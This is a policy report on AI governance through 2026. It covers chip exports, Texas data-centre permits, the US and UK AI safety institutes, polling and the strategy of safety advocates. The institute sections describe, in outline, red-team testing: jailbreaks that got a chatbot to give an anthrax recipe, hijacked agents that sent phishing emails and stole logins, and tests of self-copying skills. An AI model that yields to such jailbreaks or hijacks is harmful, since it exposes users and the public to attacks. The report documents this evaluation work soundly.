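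Trump wanted to spread American technology rather than ration it. In July 2025 he ordered an export programme that invites companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models and applications, and supports the chosen proposals with federal loans, guarantees and diplomacy. He applied the same reasoning in the Gulf. In May 2025 he and the Emirati government announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners planned a 1 GW "Stargate UAE". That November the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for each of two companies, the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Each allowance would fill less than one building at Abilene. Supporters think such sales keep the Gulf from turning to Chinese suppliers. Critics worry that chips will leak to China, and about how much computing power will eventually be under governments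 that the United States does not control.

Dropping the diffusion rule left a gap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies, which could not lawfully buy the best chips, could apparently rent them in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The rule of November 2026 is meant to close that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is tiny by current standards. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

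The Commerce Department also now requires licences for chips going to those four countries and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned buyers. The rule is much narrower than Biden's worldwide system but revives part of the same idea. The department claims that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, though Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about past deployments "contestable". In its announcement, BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, attributed the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

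In December 2025, Trump decided to allow direct sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip now two generations behind the company's best. The formal rule followed in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied to chips imported into the United States for these sales.

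*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, because Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips. At the end of 2026 the US still permits the sales, but Nvidia has not resumed them.

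### Power, neighbours and the Texas pause

Electricity is still the main limit on building data centres at home. Large conventional gas turbines can take up to seven years to arrive, so Crusoe bought smaller ones derived from jet engines for Abilene. SpaceX was sued in federal court under the Clean Air Act over its gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, which serve its Memphis-area data centres, as Skidmore reports. Opposition and litigation have held up the 9 GW Stratos project in Utah, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, and Lordstown, Ohio, home to a Stargate site, has banned future data centres.

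The biggest setback came in Texas, which had welcomed the industry. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused all new grid connections for data centres until the state had audited them. Companies had asked to connect 474 GW of load, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). The state's record demand, set that July, was 91 GW. Much of the requested load is speculative, and the chair of the state's utility commission had said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". The audit covers developers' finances, tax breaks, water use, noise and owners.

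The pause may exempt data centres that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That exemption would give developers another reason to build the gas plants that neighbours often object to. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits. The agency resumed issuing them on 16 November, after the grid operator had finished collecting information about effects on communities. Some news reports called the audit complete, but La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* gives 10 December as the date for the findings.

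Within days the agency approved 620 gas engines with a total capacity of 2,582 MW for Stargate's next Texas campus. Data centres in the state now have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

Abbott lost re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to halt approvals until the legislature passes new rules. She takes office on 19 January 2027 and says she can't stop projects that already have permits. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an industry estimate that about 25 GW is under construction in Texas. Cleanview expects the state to approve another 4 to 8 GW of gas plants before she takes office.

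## What safety work survived inside the renamed institutes?

The institutes that test frontier models cost far less than the machines governments have been buying. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The first commitments to the Genesis Mission were more than thirty times as large. Britain's AISI has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The £225 million Isambard-AI supercomputer cost as much as running the institute for nearly three and a half years. Testing depends more on skilled people than on buildings, so the gap alone doesn't prove neglect. Both institutes survived the shift from safety to opportunity, but they have fared very differently since.

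### From US AISI to CAISI

Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in February 2025. Later that month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires and that the institute was likely to lose staff. In March, WIRED reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners new instructions that no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness" and instead included a request for work on "reducing ideological bias".

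Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Yet most of the work he gave CAISI was about national security. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American models with adversaries' models and look for hidden back doors in foreign ones.

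The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that someone has already shown. By mid-2025, the danger of cyberattacks had been shown much more clearly than that of loss of control, which the statement doesn't mention. Lutnick also asked CAISI to help protect American technology from "burdensome" foreign regulation. That is an odd job for a testing body, because it gives CAISI a reason to want American models to look safe.

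Some of the technical work continued. Before the renaming, the institute's researchers had studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that someone else's AI agent will read. In 2026, CAISI still called agent hijacking a key area of focus.

The agreements with developers also survived. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the new administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

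That announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the primary source for the claim that CAISI has carried out more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations. But NIST refers to "more than 40 such evaluations" just after a sentence that covers testing both before and after release, so some of the 40 may have taken place after release. NIST says the total includes models that were still unreleased, but it doesn't name them, give results, or say how many of the tests predate the renaming.

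### What CAISI published

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's main published evaluations since then have been of Chinese models.

The first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, appeared on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

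The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The differences in security were much larger. CAISI tried a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than American ones to follow a hijacker's instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details.

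These findings are useful for anyone considering building on DeepSeek. Lutnick used them to argue that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", which promotes American AI as much as it reports the test results. The report also has weaker evidence for its claim about price than for its claims about security, since the price claim rests on a single American model that cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

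A later evaluation suggests that CAISI's researchers were willing to give the secretary bad news as well as good. In May 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier but cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI calculated the eight-month lag with a method from exam statistics. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

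pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which put them all on one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a gap that means more than ten times better odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 came out about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

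On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on those. A company would struggle to run a credible check like this on its own product, which is a good argument for having a public testing body.

### CAISI without a director

The administration hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has stood in since.

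In June the House science committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law, with $20 million a year from 2027. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. OpenAI had also asked for more money and support for the centre. The bill still has to pass Congress. Meanwhile CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

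By October CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Donald Trump had told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Trump's science adviser and his national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

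Supporters of the change hope it will bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings that embarrass American companies. The silence since the summer makes the critics' fear more plausible, but it began before the reported move and may have another cause.

### A larger institute in London

AISI grew under its new name, from about two dozen researchers in early 2024 to roughly 100 employees by May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The article put its government backing at £360 million. In October 2026 ministers promised AISI another £120 million, and £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The extra money for AISI equals nearly two years of its existing budget, but only about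 a sixth of the £750 million promised for Edinburgh's supercomputer.

Peter Kyle's letter still mentioned loss of control, and the institute continued to work on it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave results for cyberattacks, biology, safeguards and autonomy. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth of the time in early 2024. They also gave better advice than experts with doctorates on fixing failed laboratory experiments. In controlled tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Passing such tests is much easier than escaping from a guarded data centre, but few other governments were measuring these skills.

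AISI also funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million from a group of public and private backers, and had about £27 million by February 2026. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the first backers, so companies that sell AI help pay for a programme run by the body that tests their models. This gives AISI another tie to the industry, though the sums are too small to make it dependent on these companies.

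AISI has also moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, though its own pages have been inconsistent about where it sits. By 9 September 2026 a Cabinet Office spokesperson was answering questions about it, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, and in November the government's web page *AI Security Institute* listed it as part of the Cabinet Office. The move therefore happened by early September, but the exact date is unclear. The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, so AISI is now closer to the centre of power. Labour had promised to make it an arm's-length body, and the move takes it in the opposite direction.

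### How a pre-deployment test works

In both countries, companies agree to testing voluntarily and decide which version of a model the testers get. NIST says that developers often provide CAISI with models that have weakened safeguards or none. Testers need these versions because a model's refusals hide what it can do, and a criminal may later find a way around them.

Testers measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both in unusual detail. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model that was already public, so CAISI could download it without asking permission. CAISI also ran several American models for comparison.

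To measure cyber ability, CAISI gave each model a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch for the flaw. The model had to build the most powerful attack it could. Across 41 flaws, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57% of the possible attack milestones and GLM-5.2 reached 21%. CAISI tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off.

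CAISI switched the safeguards back on to test whether the models would refuse. It sent each model 30 malicious cyber requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop working attacks without saying that the purpose was malicious.

The New York Times watched four members of AISI's red team ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

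Tests of AI agents are less mature. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, told AP that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can reach the right result and still do something harmful along the way, so testers have to examine every step.

The company sees the results. In the United States, specialists from other agencies can also take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can be classified. AISI works with Britain's security agencies and publishes some of its research, but neither institute has to publish what it finds.

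When tests find a problem, the company usually tries to fix it and tells the testers what it did. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times. But neither institute can delay a release, and Trump's order of June 2026 kept American testing voluntary. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and companies sell many of those models anyway. After a bad result, the institute can use its expertise and publicity to negotiate with the company, but the company decides what to do. In the EU, the Commission can at least order a company to reduce a risk.

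### Access in the autumn of 2026

In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Five months later, Anthropic did not give AISI access to the next version.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, Mythos 5.1. De Zoete stressed that AISI still tested other leading models early and had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

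Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model.

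That reason makes some sense, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to any government that hasn't yet patched its own software, and a short wait does an ally little harm. But it is unclear how long AISI would have had to wait, and a pre-deployment test loses much of its value if it happens after release. The request also may not explain the missing Mythos model, because Anthropic had kept that model inside the United States anyway. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two refusals by Anthropic within a month.

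On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models". He said ministers had spent weeks talking to the US government and the companies to keep its early access, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported American request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement is therefore good evidence that AISI was not shut out altogether, but it does little to show that AISI had regained the access it lost. Narayan himself cautioned that a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

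A British law requiring companies to submit their models might have helped. It could have set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it could hardly have forced an American company to hand over an unreleased model against the wishes of the US government.

### What changed and what was lost

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Remit before | Testing advanced models, with bias and privacy | Misuse, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society |
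| Remit after | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models | Similar, without bias or freedom of speech and with more on crime |
| Staff | No permanent director since July 2026 | About 24 researchers in early 2024; about 100 employees in May 2026 |
| Budget | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 and again in fiscal 2026 | About £66 million a year, with £120 million more promised |
| Access | Voluntary; two companies in 2024, five by May 2026 | Voluntary; partly in doubt since September 2026 |
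| Publications | American models in 2024, then mainly Chinese ones; stopped by August 2026 | Continuing |

Bias is the clearest loss in both countries. Rishi Sunak had promised that the British institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. AISI kept some of its work on society, and its trends report covers political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. CAISI kept studying one kind of bias, which is bias toward the Chinese Communist Party. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated the party's narratives four times as often as American models did, and it later scored another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on its agreement with the party. Measuring propaganda is reasonable, but it doesn't help people whom an American model treats unfairly.

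The United States also lost compulsory reporting when Trump revoked Joe Biden's order. CAISI's agreements with companies replace part of that reporting, and they are better in one way, because CAISI can run its own tests while the order only required companies to report theirs. But a company can leave an agreement, and the order also covered training plans and large computing clusters.

The institutes' international network survived under a new name. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST lists the network's recent work on key practices and open questions in measurement. Shared methods make one country's results easier for others to trust and reuse, but they don't help a member that has no access to the model.

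### Did the word "security" protect the work?

Some supporters of AI safety were relieved in June 2025 that the American institute still existed. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission would continue under the new name, with support from both parties. The House committee's unanimous vote a year later fits that view, especially as the bill would rename the centre again to put "security" in its title. Republicans seem unlikely to vote unanimously for a body with "safety" in its name and a mandate on algorithmic fairness.

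Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the UK's AISI had explicitly dropped its focus on bias, and warned that inaction on risks like bias could turn the public against AI, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

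Both views hold up, because they concern different parts of the work. Testing for cyber and biological risks continued in both countries, while work on bias suffered in both. But the new names don't explain why the British institute has prospered and the American one has struggled. Britain gave its institute money, staff and a fair amount of freedom to publish. Renaming CAISI may have saved it from abolition, but the United States left its inadequate budget unchanged and went through two directors in four months.

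The national security label has also had a drawback that got less attention in 2025. It gives security officials a reason to decide who may see AI models and their test results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank in New York, told AP that the administration was using the label to justify secrecy at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The September request to keep new models from AISI, America's closest partner in this work, also came from a security office. AISI works with British intelligence and still publishes, so secrecy isn't inevitable, but AISI can publish only as long as ministers allow it.

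## Did the public want less regulation?

Opinion surveys give little sign that governments were following voters when they turned from AI safety to AI opportunity. In the United States, majorities in both parties wanted more regulation of AI before Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order, and they still wanted it in late 2026. But hardly any Americans based their vote on the issue in 2024, so Trump risked little by going against these majorities. In Britain, most people said laws would make them more comfortable with AI.

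### What Americans told pollsters

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, five months before the revocation. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

In spring 2025, soon after JD Vance's Paris speech, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. It ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants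 America to stay ahead of China in technology and so had no obvious reason to want this result.

Polls from autumn 2026 look similar. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults in late September. A few days later, Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 3,526 registered voters for *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The table's third 2026 poll, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026), comes from a Democratic-aligned group.

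| Poll | Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | Worried more that regulation won't go far enough | Over half | 64% | 55% |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Supports stricter government regulation | — | 80% | 61% |
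| Navigator, October 2026 | Wants more regulation | 66% | 74% | 61% |

On every question, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to choose the cautious answer, by 9 to 22 points, but a majority of them still chose it. The questions differ too much to show whether the gap between the parties has widened.

Americans also wanted someone to test AI systems before release. In the Gallup survey, 72% said independent experts should do the testing, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, ran a poll for Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. In that poll, 73% backed safety requirements for advanced models that included approval from a government board before release, a power that neither AISI nor CAISI has.

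### Slower, but still ahead of China

Support for slowing AI development is high, but it varies with the alternatives that surveys offer. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) found that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, reported that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely.

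Most people in the CBS survey also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important to have more advanced AI than other countries. So the public shared the White House's goal but did not think safety rules had to give way to it. When voters had to choose in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025).

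### The public and the experts

Pew also surveyed AI experts in 2024 and found them much more positive about the technology than the public. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. 56% of the public were very or extremely worried about AI eliminating jobs, but only 25% of the experts were.

The experts, like the public, were more often worried about too little regulation than too much, which suggests that people don't want regulation just because they don't understand AI. Among the public, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% of the experts. Similarly, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities lacked confidence in companies,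 compared with 39% of those at private companies.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt that the government could regulate AI well (70% to 54%), though Biden was still president when Pew asked. Two years later, 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well. People preferred regulators from outside politics. When Navigator asked people to choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies.

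### Britain and the EU

The fullest British survey comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The research organisation NatCen ran it in November 2024, two months before the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan (NatCen, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of the 3,513 people surveyed said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the first survey two years earlier. NatCen found that people of all political orientations widely shared this view.

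The first survey covered only Great Britain and the second the whole United Kingdom, as Modhvadia notes in *How do people feel about AI?*. Northern Ireland has less than 3% of the UK's population, so adding it can explain only about one point of the ten-point rise. A bigger limitation is that the researchers asked about everyday uses of AI in areas such as policing, healthcare and finance. The results are therefore better evidence of public opinion on the kind of rules the EU postponed than on Labour's bill for frontier developers.

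In December 2025 the institute published further findings, which the blog Mr Branding (2025) reproduced. In these, 89% of people supported independent oversight of AI, and 59% did not trust the government. Nuala Polo, who leads the institute's UK policy work, told TechRound that there was a "major misalignment" between what the public wanted and what the government was offering.

In the European Commission's spring 2024 Eurobarometer survey, more than 60% of respondents viewed robots and AI in the workplace favourably, but 84% thought the technology needed careful management to protect workers' privacy and ensure transparency. This is some evidence of public support for the AI Act's rules on hiring and managing workers, which the EU later postponed, but it is weak evidence of what Europeans thought about frontier models.

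### How far to trust the numbers

People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, especially on a subject they haven't thought about much. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Both can be true, but the overlap means that a large majority for one proposed safeguard doesn't rule out a large majority for its opposite.

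General questions also get more agreement than specific ones. In the Gallup survey, 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but only 54% said the US government should write the rules for companies. About as many (53%) wanted companies to write shared rules, and people could choose both.

Two Ipsos polls from autumn 2026 show how much the wording matters. In the Reuters poll, 62% of voters said that AI *could* get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. In the ABC News and Washington Post poll, 33% of adults saw a *high risk* of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Campaigners and sceptics could both truthfully cite these polls to support their view of public opinion.

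Many of the questions also leave out the drawbacks of a rule. For example, MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, and "bipartisan" is an appealing word. Gallup and Fox mentioned a drawback, but only an abstract one, such as slower development. Few people have had to choose between a safety rule and something they would miss.

The best evidence against this objection is a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, conducted in July and August 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, yet majorities in both parties favoured all five proposals for regulating AI that the researchers took from Congress. The exact percentages in these polls are not very reliable, but the general finding of support for regulation is hard to dismiss because it appears in polls with different sponsors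 and wordings.

### Why the majority didn't get its way

Very few American voters named AI as their top issue in the 2024 presidential election. For Gallup's *2024 Final Presidential Preelection Poll* (2024), 907 registered voters who planned to vote named the most important issue in their choice. The economy came first with 21%, followed by immigration with 13%. Gallup listed answers given by as few as 1% of respondents, but AI wasn't among them, and all the unlisted answers together came to 2%. A month earlier, for its *2024 Presidential Election Fall Benchmark* (2024), Gallup had asked about the importance of 22 issues, including trade, energy and relations with Russia, but not AI.

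Political scientists have studied whether majorities like this one get their way. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared nearly 1,800 proposed policy changes with opinion polls and the positions of interest groups. They found that wealthy people and organised business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had almost none. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues, which makes it hard to separate their influence. A less disputed finding is that American government resists change of any kind. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a new policy, they got it less than half the time.

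That resistance helps explain why Congress passed no AI safety law, but it did not protect Biden's order. Trump could remove the reporting duty by signing an order, but replacing it by statute required both houses of Congress to pass a bill.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) fits the case better. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several countries and argued that business usually wins on technical subjects that voters don't follow, but loses much of its advantage once they take an interest. A reporting duty that begins at 10²⁶ operations is highly technical. The companies it covers know what it costs them and can pay lobbyists to oppose it, while each citizen gains only a slightly lower chance of a disaster that may never happen. A ten-year ban on state AI laws is much easier to understand, which may be one reason the Senate rejected it by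 99 votes to 1.

Governments could also say that voters cared most about growth. Britain was one of the few rich countries where young people were unusually worried about the economy and the cost of living in 2025, according to AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026). But voters who wanted growth did not necessarily want it to come from lightly regulated AI. In the Reuters poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60% for illegal immigration. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half considered promoting innovation that important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

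Distrust of government also made the majority easier to ignore. Politicians may not get much credit for promising a new AI regulator to people who doubt that government can regulate AI.

### Did opinion change in 2026?

In December 2025, only 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, according to Navigator. By August 2026 the figure was 11%, and it rose to 16% in September and 21% in October. Few other measures moved as much:

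| What people said | Earlier | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is among the top five priorities (Navigator) | 7%, December 2025 | 21% |
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator) | 60%, December 2025 | 66% |
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos) | About the same, August 2025 | 62% |
| The US government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters/Ipsos) | 49%, August 2025 | 57% |
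| Technology could make my job obsolete (Gallup, workers only) | 20%, a year earlier | 27% |

The last row comes from *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). Attention changed most, while opinion hardened somewhat on jobs and war, and perhaps on regulation, though chance alone could produce a difference of about four points between two polls of 1,000 people each. The fear of losing control of AI, which most voters already held a year earlier, hardly changed, even after that summer's attacks by AI agents. The bigger rise in general concern about AI came before governments turned from safety to opportunity. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited grew from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to about half in 2023, and was still 51% when Pew asked in August 2024.

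Even in October 2026, AI only matched crime and taxes in Navigator's poll, far behind the cost of living (61%). The economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities just before the midterms (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Some of the new attention to AI may also have had little to do with frontier models. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll opposed building new data centres, and people who worry about a data centre's noise or its effect on their electricity bill may name AI as a priority without having a view on pre-deployment testing.

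## How did AI safety advocates change their strategy?

Most Americans wanted stricter AI rules, but few voted on the issue, so campaigners could not rely on public opinion to get laws passed. Their early demands had been large. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and that May even Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate. After Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 and Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order, most advocates asked governments for less, gave different reasons for it and looked for new allies, while others concluded that they had been asking for too little.

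### Arguing from national security

The Institute for Law & AI's response to the White House's action plan in July 2025 illustrates the new vocabulary. None of Bullock's ten highlights concerned discrimination, while four concerned weapons, defence or foreign rivals: tests for national security risks, interpretability research for military use, protecting laboratories from theft, and enforcing chip export controls. On theft, he cited Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had warned in his essay *Situational Awareness* that China could steal the laboratories' model weights and secrets. He also praised planning for AI emergencies because it makes the country more resilient "without directly burdening innovation".

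Many advocates had worried about bioweapons and cyberattacks from the start, so this was partly a change of emphasis. It probably made an administration that disliked the word "safety" more willing to listen to them. The plan gave CAISI a testing role, but Congress has not passed the bill to establish the centre in law, and federal testing is still voluntary.

### What California gave up and kept

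On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law. The table compares the vetoed text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with the final law as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

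| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs, plus expensive modifications of such models | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
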